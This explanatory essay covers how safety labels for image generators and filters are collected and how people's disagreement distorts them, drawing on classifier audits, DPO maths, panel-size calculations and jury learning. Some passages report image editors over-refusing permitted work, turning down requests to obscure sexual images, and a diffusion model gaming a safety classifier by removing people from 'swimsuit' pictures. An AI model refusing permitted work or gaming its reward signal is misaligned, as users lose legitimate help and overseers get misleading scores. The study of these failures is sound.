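A filter gives the same picture the same score every time, even when the score is wrong. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three classifiers for "not safe for work" images. Researchers had used them to clean datasets, and one, CLIP-distance, was the safety checker in the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. The audit used two collections of photographs, one gathered loosely from the web and one, MSCOCO, of ordinary scenes. The table shows the share of pictures each classifier flagged.

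| Classifier | Web: women | Web: men | MSCOCO: women | MSCOCO: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Leu and colleagues assumed every picture was safe, so they counted each flag as an error. This assumption is weaker for the web pictures, because some of the flagged ones were fairly sexual in tone. The MSCOCO results are better evidence of error, and CLIP-classifier still flagged women about six times as often as men in that dataset. Many of the flagged women were playing sports, eating or posing for a camera.

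To find out why, the researchers mapped which parts of each picture influenced the result. CLIP-classifier often responded to women's faces, in one case even though a man beside the woman was showing far more skin. CLIP-distance also flagged sausages and the holes in doughnuts, which the other two classifiers passed. No sensible rule makes a face or a doughnut unsafe, so these are errors. But the errors about women are all biased in the same direction, and a model trained on such labels would probably learn that bias.

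These classifiers are now several years old, so the rates are not a reliable guide to current filters. They also gave different results on the same 11,106 web pictures: NSFW-CNN flagged 68, CLIP-distance 520 and CLIP-classifier 834.

### Five measures of the same images

Newer tools also disagree, as LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma did on DIVE's disputed pictures. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for suppressing nudity in Stable Diffusion images. The method was tested as an add-on to two existing safeguards, SLD and SAFREE, and compared with an earlier add-on, SGF. Each combination produced 1,000 images from prompts designed to get past safeguards. Four automatic tools judged the images, as did five doctoral students who did not know which method had made each one.

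| Judge | SLD, earlier add-on | SLD, new add-on | SAFREE, earlier add-on | SAFREE, new add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.7% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 16.7% |
| Q16 | 31.2% | 18.1% | 43.7% | 17.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 43.1% | 12.8% | 51.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.2% | 12.1% | 48.7% | 6.9% |
| Students | 44.1% | 15.3% | 47.9% | 13.1% |

In the first column, the share of images labeled unsafe ranges from 29.7% to 44.1%. NudeNet's labels must therefore differ from the students' on at least 144 of the 1,000 images, and probably on more, since two sets of labels can have the same unsafe rate but flag different images.

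NudeNet found fewer unsafe images than Llama Guard 4 after the earlier add-on but more after the new one, so the tools differ in more than strictness. Perhaps the new add-on mostly left mild nudity, which a nudity detector flags but a general safety model allows. If so, the tools were applying different definitions, and neither was necessarily wrong. NudeNet's figure also depends on the chosen threshold, since it is the share of images given a nudity probability above 0.6.

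The new add-on did better under all five judges, so such tests can still be useful even though the size of the improvement depended on the judge. With SAFREE, the add-on cut the unsafe rate by 60% when judged by Q16, 73% by the students and 86% by ShieldGemma 2.

### What image editors accept

Companies can also enforce similar policies very differently. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested image editors with 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures in 11 categories, using scores from OpenAI's moderation tool to choose clear cases. Each picture came with the same nine instructions: three neutral (such as improving the quality), three that would reduce the risk (such as obscuring sensitive parts) and three with a harmful purpose. The table shows how many requests involving unsafe sexual pictures each system accepted.

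| System | Requests accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 Mini (OpenAI) | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Google) | 24.4% |
| Qwen Image Edit, hosted by Alibaba | 38.1% |
| Qwen Image Edit, run locally | 100% |

All three companies prohibit unsafe sexual images, so the gaps probably come more from differences in enforcement than from differences in policy. The hosted Qwen system is based on the same open model as the local one, which suggests that most of its refusals come from filters Alibaba adds around the model. The systems date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

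A lower acceptance rate is not necessarily better. Yang, Wu and colleagues think an editor should accept requests that reduce the risk, and one that accepted all of those and no others would have a rate of 33%. OpenAI's system accepted about 40 of the 270 requests, so it must have turned down at least 50 of the 90 risk-reducing ones, which asked it to obscure or anonymise something in a sexual picture.

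Whether the image editors blocked a request depended more on the instruction than on the picture. Across all categories, the Google and OpenAI systems blocked 87% and 82% of requests with a harmful purpose, but only 24% and 22% of neutral requests about unsafe pictures. The picture made the most difference for sexual content. The systems differed more on politics, where OpenAI's accepted 70.4% of requests involving unsafe pictures and Google's accepted 34.8%.

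### Mistake, different rule or missing context?

It can be hard to tell a filter's mistake from a disagreement about the rule. Singh and colleagues took 336 pictures that Bluesky had labelled and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. Bluesky's published rules flagged 47 of these similar posts, and the researchers judged another 36 to be unsafe. In 22 of the 36, the classifier had detected a relevant feature, but its score fell short of Bluesky's threshold, which is as high as 0.98 for underwear. Those 22 look like mistakes, and a lower threshold would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms.

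The other 14 pictures scored highly on features that Bluesky's rules don't cover, such as cleavage, bare male chests and suggestive poses. Singh and colleagues count these as blind spots, but Bluesky may not consider cleavage unsafe. If so, the company and the researchers disagree about the rule, and the software worked as intended.

Bluesky applied a self-harm label to posts of an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, which people had shared to protest against the erasure of slavery from history. The scars are visible, but a classifier that only detects injuries cannot determine who caused them or why someone is sharing the picture, so neither a new threshold nor an extra feature would help.

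Human reviewers face the same difficulty when a rule tells them to ignore context. In *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decisions in three of four cases. Meta banned pictures of bare-chested Indigenous women even in non-sexual settings, with occasional exceptions, such as for newsworthy posts. In *Ban on Showing Indigenous Nudity Disproportionately Limits Expression*, the Board objected to the ban itself because such nudity is part of some peoples' beliefs and customs.

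Leaving out context can also make a rule too lenient. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) concerns an AI-generated video that impersonated a woman, showing her in a tight dress with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta decided that the video didn't violate its nudity policy and left it up for adults. In apparently the same case, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the post and recommended treating AI-generated sexualised impersonation of a real person as a sign that the person had not consented.

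## What happens when a few people's labels train an image model?

A label used to train an image model changes the model, and so affects every picture it makes afterwards. Nobody can therefore appeal against the label, as someone can when a moderator mislabels a picture they posted. The effect of a doubtful label depends on how the training method uses it and how many people did the labelling.

### The DPO loss

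Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed DPO for language models. For a pair in which someone preferred output A to output B, the method calculates

loss = −log σ( β log[π(A) / π₀(A)] − β log[π(B) / π₀(B)] )

Training adjusts the model to make this number as small as possible on average over all the labelled pairs.

- π(A) and π(B) are the probabilities that the model in training produces A or B in response to the prompt.
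- π₀(A) and π₀(B) are the same probabilities for a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before training. Each logarithm therefore starts at zero and turns positive if training makes that output more likely.
- β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The larger β is, the less a given preference changes the probabilities.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability.

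Each update makes A more likely and B less likely. The updates are largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without this weighting.

The probability that a diffusion model will produce a particular picture is hard to calculate, so preference training uses a substitute, which Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The method adds noise to the preferred and rejected pictures and measures how accurately the new model and a reference model can identify that noise. The loss falls if the new model improves on the reference more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one. Because only the difference counts, the loss can also fall when the model gets worse at both pictures, if it gets worse at the rejected one faster. Fu, Wang and colleagues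 (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, found that the standard method can increase the error on both, and they proposed weakening the push away from the rejected picture when it would make the model worse at the preferred one.

D3PO instead treats each of 20 denoising steps as a separate decision and assumes that if a person preferred the final picture, every step towards it was better too. Yang and colleagues also assumed, in their experiment on distorted figures, that any picture the rater had not marked as deformed was better than any picture the rater had. If they built the safety pairs in the same way, one rater's "unsafe" tag on a single picture in a set of seven produced six pairs, and so 120 comparisons over the 20 steps.

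A rater's strictness therefore also affects when training stops. If a lenient rater tags none of the seven pictures, the set produces no pairs and has no effect. A strict rater who tags the mildest hint of cleavage keeps producing pairs, so the model keeps changing. In D3PO, each round's model becomes the reference for the next round, so β limits how far the model moves in one round but does not tie it to the original.

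### A 60–40 split

DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which every output has an unseen reward, r. The share of people who prefer A to B, q, depends on the gap between the two rewards:

q = σ(r_A − r_B), which gives r_A − r_B = log( q / (1 − q) )

If 60% of people prefer A, the gap is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. It is 2.20 if 90% prefer A and 4.60 if 99% do.

If ten people label the same pair and six choose A, the average loss is lowest when the model's gap is 0.41, which correctly matches the 60% who chose A. But if only one of those six people labels the pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 to 0.11 at 2.20 and 0.01 at 4.60. The single label doesn't show whether 40% of people disagreed or only 1% did.

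In practice, training ends after a limited number of steps, and a model cannot fit every pair separately. It tends to treat similar pictures alike. If many people each label one of many similar pairs, about 40% of the labels will favour B, and the model can learn roughly the right gap even though no pair was labelled twice. If one person labels all those pairs, the labels will mostly agree. A large dataset with one label per pair can therefore contain evidence of disagreement if many people labelled it, but almost none if one person did.

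Recording the split correctly doesn't make the model reproduce it, either. In theory, a model that fits the preferences perfectly multiplies the reference model's odds of producing A rather than B by

( q / (1 − q) )^(1/β)

A 60–40 preference multiplies the odds by 1.5 when β is 1. When β is 0.1, it multiplies them by about 58, so B nearly disappears. Diffusion versions put β on a different scale (Lei and colleagues set it to 5,000), so these factors don't carry over directly. But a developer who wants the model to keep making some pictures of a disputed kind cannot assume that 60–40 labels will produce a 60–40 mix.

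### How often a panel contradicts the majority

Suppose each person would label an image either "safe" or "unsafe", and a team picks a panel of raters at random. The table shows how often the panel would label an image "unsafe" when most people would label it "safe".

| Share of people who say "unsafe" | One rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
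| 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% |
| 45% | 45% | 43% | 41% | 31% |

Adding raters helps less when people disagree more about an image. If 5% of people object to an image, the majority vote of three raters is wrong less than once in 100 times. If 40% object, going from one rater to five only reduces the error rate from 40% to 32%, and even 25 raters get it wrong about one time in seven.

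When two raters disagree, there is no majority, so the label depends on how the team breaks ties. If 40% of people object to an image, it gets labeled unsafe 64% of the time when one rater's objection is enough, and 16% of the time when both must object.

Some of these errors cancel out over a large batch, since a panel that is too strict about one picture may be too lenient about the next. What doesn't cancel is the raters' overall strictness. Let s be the standard deviation of raters' overall unsafe rates, n the number of raters, u the typical unsafe rate and N the number of images, each labelled once. If the raters share the images equally, the error in the panel's unsafe rate is roughly

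error² = s² / n + u(1 − u) / N

Suppose that raters mark 30% of images unsafe on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between raters. If two raters share 1,000 images, their estimate of that average will typically be off by 7.2 points. If they share 10,000, the number Yang and colleagues' model generated for the safety experiment, it will be off by 7.1. Adding images reduces only the error from sampling images, which was already small. Eight raters sharing 1,000 images would be off by about 3.8 points, so adding six raters would help much more than adding 9,000 images.

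This assumes the team draws its raters at random from the people the model will serve. If the raters all come from one laboratory, any bias they share adds error that the formula leaves out.

### Why a checker adds less than a second rater

The D3PO panel didn't consist of two independent raters, because the second person checked the first one's tags. Suppose that the checker would have labelled some images differently but lets the existing tag stand in 80% of those cases. The final unsafe rate is then 80% the first person's and 20% the checker's:

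error = 10 × √(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 8.2 points

One person working alone would have an error of 10 points, and two independent raters would have an error of 7.1. The checker therefore reduces the error by only about 60% as much as a second independent rater would. On a single disputed picture, the checker may not reduce it at all. If 40% of people would call the picture unsafe, the final label is "unsafe" 40% of the time, whether the first person's opinion stands or the checker's does.

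Checking catches slips, such as a misplaced click or a naked figure in the background that the first person missed. But it also erases the evidence that the two people disagreed, unless the team keeps both original answers. Two independent raters would disagree about such a picture 48% of the time, and those disagreements would show the team which images were contentious.

### Two communities in one dataset

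More raters would not solve every problem. Suppose that 70% of the raters come from a community where people prefer picture A with probability 0.9, and 30% come from one where people prefer it with probability 0.2. Over many labels, A wins

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

or 69% of the time. The corresponding reward gap is 0.80, while the true gaps are 2.20 in the larger community and −1.39 in the smaller one. The training data would look the same if everyone belonged to one mildly divided community. A model that then always produced A would go against the preferences of 10% of people in the larger community and 80% in the smaller one.

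A small panel might include no one from the smaller community. Two raters picked at random would both come from the larger community 49% of the time, and five would all come from it 17% of the time.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this problem hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's labels but is missing from the model's training data, such as who the rater was, what instructions they had or what they imagined the picture was for. They proved that standard preference learning then ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by the average probability that people prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, so real training only tends toward this ranking. The result should also apply to DPO, which fits the same Bradley–Terry model.

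The Borda count can give odd results. Suppose a model produces three pictures for the prompt "beach holiday": a couple in swimwear, an empty beach and a folded towel. Sixty percent of the raters like the couple best and the towel least. The other 40% object to the swimwear, so they like the beach best and the couple least.

| Picture | Share who prefer it to each of the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
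| Couple | 60% to the beach, 60% to the towel | 0.60 |
| Beach | 40% to the couple, 100% to the towel | 0.70 |
| Towel | 40% to the couple, 0% to the beach | 0.20 |

The empty beach ranks first, although 60% of raters prefer the couple to it. If the team had never generated the towel picture, the couple would have ranked first. The choice of pictures to compare can therefore change which one the model learns to favour, even if no rater changes their mind.

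Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but may greatly harm poorer students. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover people's average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The same problem arises for an image model when most people slightly prefer a picture and a few find it degrading. Giving more weight to strong feelings isn't clearly safer, though, because the people with the most extreme views would then have the most influence.

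Preference learning still ranks outputs by their average benefit when hidden context only adds random variation that is independent and equally large for every output. Labelers' fatigue and misplaced clicks reasonably fit this condition, but a community's objection to one kind of picture does not.

### A score with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each output a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something hidden is affecting the labels. They tested the method on a dataset of chatbot answers in which half the labels record which answer was more helpful and half record which was more harmless. They did not mark for the model which labels were which.

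To measure hidden context, they calculated how much of the variation in scores the outputs could explain. In one version of the method, this was 89% for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected that the combined labels followed two different standards.

They then used the spread to score answers more cautiously, judging each one by nearly the worst score in its range (the lowest 1%). The table shows how often each scoring model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots, and how often it gave the higher score to the answer people had found more helpful on ordinary prompts.

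| Scoring model, trained on both kinds of label | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The spread alone didn't help, since both new models did worse than the standard one until the researchers added the caution. The better version then roughly halved the rate of harmful choices but scored two points lower on helpfulness.

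For images, a spread of scores would help find disputed pictures, but the cautious rule of judging each picture by its worst plausible score is harder to justify. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't be tricked into harmful answers. If the dispute is about swimwear, though, the rule would let a small group of strict raters decide for everybody. The method also needs conflicting labels. If one person tagged every image, the spread could reflect that person's inconsistency but not anyone else's views.

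### Swimsuits without people

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) shows what a blunt training signal can do. Its method, DRaFT, uses another model to score each finished picture, calculates how small changes to the image model would alter that score, and adjusts the image model accordingly. In one experiment, the score came from a "not safe for work" classifier. Before training, the prompt "swimsuit" mostly produced people wearing swimsuits. Afterwards, it produced swimsuits laid flat, with nobody in them.

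Clark and colleagues present this as a success, because "swimsuit" can mean either the garment or a person wearing it, and the garment alone is safer. They may be right for a children's app. A clothing shop or a swimming club would probably call it a failure, and few people would say that a swimmer in a swimsuit is unsafe. The classifier gave each picture a score without a reason, and removing the person evidently improved the score. Anyone who measured the result with the same classifier would have seen only an improvement. The paper describes the change but gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

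The same method went too far on other goals. When Clark and colleagues trained a model to make images that were hard to compress, it eventually drew an octopus with more than eight arms. Models trained for beauty repeatedly produced nearly the same high-scoring picture. The best remedy they found for this overfitting was to scale down the finished adjustment, which worked better than stopping early or penalising the model for moving away from the original. Scaling down would presumably bring back some pictures of swimmers, along with some unsafe ones.

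A human tag can be just as imprecise. If a rater marks a picture of a woman in a bikini "unsafe", the label doesn't record whether the problem is the pose, the bikini or the woman. The model has to learn from the differences between that picture and the untagged ones, and with few raters and few prompts it may learn the wrong difference.

Preference labels also become a less clear measure of safety when they combine it with other goals. In *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Huang and Wei (2024) had the AI model GPT-4 Vision score images for how well they followed the prompt, beauty, realism and harmlessness, then averaged the four scores to decide which image was better. An image that scored 2 for harmlessness and 5 for everything else would average 4.25 and beat an image that scored 4 on everything. A model trained on that pair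 would learn to prefer the more harmful image.

### Who labels now?

Small groups of people still do some of the labelling, as they did for Zhang and colleagues' DiSCO. In *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) used people's answers to train a second model that scores how harmful a picture is. They suggest yes-or-no labels for targets with clear guidelines, which they think nudity has, and rankings for vaguer targets such as an artist's style. Meta's many internal notes about nipples suggest that nudity isn't such an easy case. Small groups also judge results. In *ExploreNet* (2026), graduate student volunteers compared generated images but didn't label them for safety.

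Crowds mostly label general preferences. Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset, holds about 851,000 choices that web users made between pairs of images. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) still trains on it, and notes that its roughly one million entries cover only about 59,000 different prompts. Many people's choices about similar pictures can reveal a split in opinion, as explained above, but these choices record which picture people liked, not which one they considered safe.

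For safety, several recent methods use software to label preferences. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, had a language model list 723 unsafe concepts, write a prompt for each kind of scene, and rewrite the prompt without the unsafe part. An image model then drew both versions, and the picture from the unsafe prompt was labeled as rejected without anyone looking at it. This saves the cost of paying annotators, but an unsafe prompt doesn't always produce an unsafe picture. An automatic check by Liu and colleagues estimated a 43% probability of inappropriate content for their dataset, while a broader check by Lei and colleagues estimated 86% for the dataset's unsafe prompts. The checks measure different things and may have covered different prompts, so neither figure is a reliable error rate.

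Lei and colleagues tried to deal with disagreement by giving the model a description of the user. They invented 1,000 users, each with an age, gender, religion and state of health, and had GPT-4.1-mini infer what each would want to ban. For the same pair of pictures, the safe one is then labelled as preferred for users who ban violence and the violent one for users who allow it. This is a sensible answer to Siththaranjan and colleagues' problem, because the model now sees context that was hidden. But the preferences are a language model's guesses about what, for example, a 60-year-old Christian woman with depression would find offensive, and religion and age are poor guides to what any one person thinks.

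Three experts checked 300 of the dataset's items and reached a kappa of 0.83, much higher than the scores in other studies, because they were asked a different question. Lei and colleagues asked whether a picture clearly showed a named concept, such as a weapon, and whether the rewritten prompt had removed it. They didn't ask whether the picture was unsafe, or whether a real person with the user's profile would object to it. The high kappa is therefore good evidence that people recognise the same things in a picture, but it doesn't show whether they agree on which pictures are unsafe.

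*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) relies on CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as points in the same space, and treats safety as a direction in that space. The method uses no classifier trained on safe and unsafe examples, so individual images don't need labels, but a person still has to choose the direction.

Researchers have some evidence that AI labels can replace human ones. According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a diffusion model trained with DPO on AI feedback performed about as well as one trained on human preferences. Wu and colleagues' scoring model, trained on GPT-4 Vision's choices, predicted human choices with 70.5% average accuracy, compared with 71.3% for the best model trained on human labels. Both results concern which picture people like overall, so they don't show that AI labels match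 human judgements of safety.

A single AI labeller also counts as a panel of one. GPT-4 Vision made 1.2 million choices for Wu and colleagues, but n is still 1 in the formula for strictness. An AI model may well be closer to average opinion than a randomly chosen person, because it has learned from many people's writing. But this needs checking, since LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma often flagged different pictures in DIVE.

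### When two or three people are enough

A small panel is enough when almost everybody would give the same answer. If 95% of people would call an image unsafe, a majority vote of three people will miss it less than 1% of the time. Close-up pornography and pictures of mutilation probably get close to that level of agreement if the question is only whether they belong in a general-purpose app. Labels from two people could therefore be enough to fine-tune a model not to produce such pictures by accident, and a third person would be useful for settling ties.

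Two or three people can also be enough when the team has already settled whose standard counts. If a company has decided to ban visible nipples, it only needs raters who can spot them, and a checker is well suited to catching the ones they miss. A small panel can also work for a narrow audience that it knows well, such as a hospital that wants anatomical drawings but no gore in its waiting-room leaflets.

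A few people's judgements of suggestive pictures, stereotypes and local symbols are a poor substitute for everyone's. With a standard deviation of 10 points between raters, a team would need about 25 raters, drawn from all the communities the model is meant to serve, to bring the typical error in strictness down to two points. Yang and colleagues' two raters were probably enough to remove outright pornography. But their prompts, such as "ambiguous beauty" and "provocative art", were likely to produce many borderline pictures, and another pair's labels for those could have trained a noticeably different model.

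## How can safety labels be collected when people disagree?

A team can estimate the average rate of "unsafe" labels more accurately by spreading the same number of labels over more people. In the earlier example, two people sharing 10,000 images typically misjudged that rate by 7.1 points. If a hundred people labelled 100 images each, the typical error would be 1.1 points. The extra cost is mostly in recruiting and instructing more people.

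This makes the labels depend less on two people's taste, but it doesn't show which pictures people disagree about. Finding those requires several people to rate the same picture, which leaves less money for other pictures.

### Ten thousand labels, two ways

Suppose the hundred raters can either label 10,000 images once each or label 400 images 25 times each. Either plan needs 10,000 labels, which would cost between $1,000 and $7,000 at $0.10 to $0.70 per label, the range that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives for comparing two texts.

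| | 10,000 images, one rating each | 400 images, 25 ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the overall "unsafe" rate | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Chance of contradicting the majority on an image that 40% of people call unsafe | 40% | 15% |
| Typical error in the estimated share who call that image unsafe | No usable estimate | 10 points |

The figure of 1.6 is based on the assumption that about a quarter of the variation in labels comes from the images themselves, roughly as in DIVE. Rating 10,000 images once each shows the model far more kinds of scene, and it can still learn the average opinion from similar images because many people did the labelling. Rating 400 images 25 times each shows the team which images people disagree about, but gives the model few images to train on.

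In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this trade-off for testing models rather than training them. They compared two models, one whose answers followed the same pattern as people's and a noisier version of it. The table shows how often 2,500 ratings, modelled on a dataset of toxic comments, put the better model ahead. One score compared majority votes, and the other compared the full split of opinion on each item.

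| Items × ratings per item | Score based on majority votes | Score based on the full split |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 × 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 500 × 5 | 70% | 78% |
| 100 × 25 | 56% | 77% |
| 25 × 100 | 41% | 82% |
| 10 × 250 | 23% | 87% |

For majority votes, adding items clearly worked better than adding raters. For the full split, 25 ratings per item did no better than five and worse than one. Other tests in the paper give stronger support for collecting more ratings per item. When the score used the full split, the smallest budgets that reliably separated the two models were 250 to 1,000 ratings, and they worked best with at least 40 ratings per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), conclude that the usual three to five raters are often too few and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. That is reasonable advice for measuring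 disagreement, but the table shows that it isn't a general rule.

These simulations treated every rating as coming from a new person. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tracked who had rated what. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated whole batches of 20 comments. When the researchers accounted for this, the number of ratings needed to compare models by majority vote rose from 500 to 2,500. An image team should therefore shuffle its raters across images instead of giving each batch to a fixed group.

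Most evidence about training comes from text. In *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With 1,000 labels, training on 500 examples rated twice gave 61.4% accuracy, and training on 1,000 examples rated once gave 60.2%. With 150,000 labels, they replaced 5,000 examples rated once with 500 examples rated ten times each, and trained on those 500 last. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 64.6%. The examples with ten ratings came from the same collection as the test set, which may explain part of the gain.

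Extra ratings of the same item soon become less useful. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) used some people's ratings of the emotion in a line of dialogue to predict another person's rating. Across three datasets, the first extra rating improved the prediction about two and a half to three times as much as the second. With a small budget, it therefore makes sense to collect a second rating for every image before collecting a third for any.

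Adding raters also can't make opposing groups agree. In simulations of image annotation, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports that agreement scores improved little beyond six to eight raters. The scores stayed noticeably lower when the raters belonged to two sizeable groups with different conventions.

### Training on the split

If 15 of 25 people prefer picture A to picture B, a team can record "60% prefer A" instead of "A wins". For DPO, the loss for that pair becomes

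loss = −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m)

Here q is the share of people who prefer A, and m is the quantity inside the σ in the original DPO loss. When q is 1, this is the original loss. When q is 0.6, the loss is lowest at σ(m) = 0.6, so strengthening the model's preference for A beyond that point raises the loss.

Researchers have tested the idea mainly on classifiers. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained some classifiers on majority votes and others on the full split of raters' answers. Training on the split brought predictions closer to the raters' answers without significantly reducing accuracy. They report an average improvement of 32%, but in their results the improvement was 32% only for photographs of objects. It was 16% for politeness and 13% for sentence pairs.

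Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, also used photographs of objects. Training on the split in people's votes cut calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, from 0.070 to 0.019. They also tested a simple alternative to averaging the votes, which is to show the model one person's vote on each pass through the data and a different person's on the next. With five to 50 votes per picture, this did slightly better than averaging, though each comparison used only five training runs. With all the votes, the two methods performed about equally well.

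The number of raters a team needs depends on what it wants to learn. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 990 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by at least 58 people. Training on three people's ratings captured 90% of the possible improvement in matching the split of opinion, but only 62% of the improvement in identifying which conversations people disagreed about. With 20 raters, the figures were 97% and 90%. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures polarisation between groups, also found little benefit beyond about 20 raters per item.

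Making a model less confident about everything is no substitute for labels that record disagreement. Kohli tried this on sentence pairs, and the model's uncertainty tracked human disagreement no better than it did after training on majority votes.

Another way to reduce the number of raters needed is to ask each one for probabilities instead of a single answer. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) reports that, for photographs of objects, this worked about as well as single answers from 8.5 times as many people. Each answer takes longer, though, so it's unclear how much effort this saves overall. The probabilities also describe each rater's own doubt, which is different from disagreement between raters. Two people may disagree about whether a nude is acceptable even though both are completely sure of their answers.

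For image safety, the split is probably more useful in a filter than in the generator. As the DPO example showed, a generator trained on 60–40 preferences may almost stop making the less popular picture. A filter that predicts what share of people would object lets each product set its own limit. A children's app could block anything that more than 5% of people would call unsafe, and a drawing tool for adults could set the limit at 60%, without relabelling the images.

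### Choosing the jury

An average over all raters still gives the largest group the most votes. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the developer chooses whose votes count. The method trains a model on labels from raters in different groups to predict how each rater would judge a new example. The developer then divides the seats on a jury among the groups. The system repeatedly draws raters to fill those seats and averages each jury's predicted verdicts. The final verdict is the median of these averages.

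Suppose that 10% of most people, but 80% of people with dwarfism, would call a certain picture demeaning. On a jury of 12 with one seat for a person with dwarfism, the expected share of "unsafe" votes is

(11 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.8) / 12 ≈ 16%

With six such seats, half the jury, it is 45%, which is not enough to reject the picture by majority vote. With eight it is 57%. The developer has to decide how much say the group should have, but others can now see that choice and challenge it, or try a different jury without collecting new labels.

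The verdicts are predictions, and they are likely to be least accurate for groups with few raters in the data. How jury seats are divided among groups also matters less when a group's members disagree with one another, as they did in DIVE. But disagreements between groups can be lopsided. Rastogi and colleagues found that women also flagged most of the pairs that men flagged, so a jury of men would miss more of the women's objections than a jury of women would miss of the men's.

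### Following a stated policy

A team can also train a filter to apply whatever written policy it is given, instead of seeking one label per image. The filter takes the policy as input along with the image, so a company can change the policy for another country, age group or product by editing the text.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether image filters adjust when the policy changes, using 265 images, each judged under an average of between seven and eight policies. Existing filters often failed to adjust. The paper's own filter was trained on pairs in which the same image appears with one policy that blocks it and another that allows it. Training rewards telling the two policies apart, so the filter can't succeed by learning that certain images are always bad. Its average score was 76.9, the best in the comparison but still too low to leave it unsupervised.

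Piao and colleagues, who built SafeEditBench, instead train a model with reinforcement learning. The model explains why an image complies with or violates the supplied policy, and receives a reward when its verdict matches the correct label for that policy.

Both methods need labels that depend on the policy, so annotators must judge the same picture under several rules. That should be easier than getting people to agree on one meaning of "unsafe", because a small trained panel can apply a detailed rule fairly consistently. The filter still needs information about the setting, and somebody has to choose the policy.

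### Can AI models replace the raters?

AI models can label images cheaply, without anyone having to look at gore. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes a method where a model labels the data and criticises its own labels, then people check the doubtful ones. If the model is wrong on 15% of items, people should check about 15% plus a small margin. On four of six datasets, checking that extra margin nearly eliminated the harm to the final model from missed errors.

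Scoring labels as right or wrong is little help when people legitimately disagree. A model may match the majority on most pictures and still fail to predict which ones will divide people. Asking the model 25 times doesn't show what 25 people would think, because the differences between its answers come from randomness in the model, not differences in people's values.

DIVE is still the most direct evidence for images, and in it the small Gemma model's scores matched people's only weakly. Newer and larger models may do much better. A team can check by having people rate a few hundred pictures and comparing the model's predicted split with the actual split for each picture. Until a model passes this test, it is safer to use it to apply a written rule or to choose which images people should review than to treat its scores as the public's view.

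### From pilot to training set

These methods work best together. A team with 10,000 labels to spend on a pilot could proceed as follows.

1. **Name the setting and set aside what the law decides.** "Would this be acceptable in a drawing app for adults?" is easier to answer than "Is this unsafe?"
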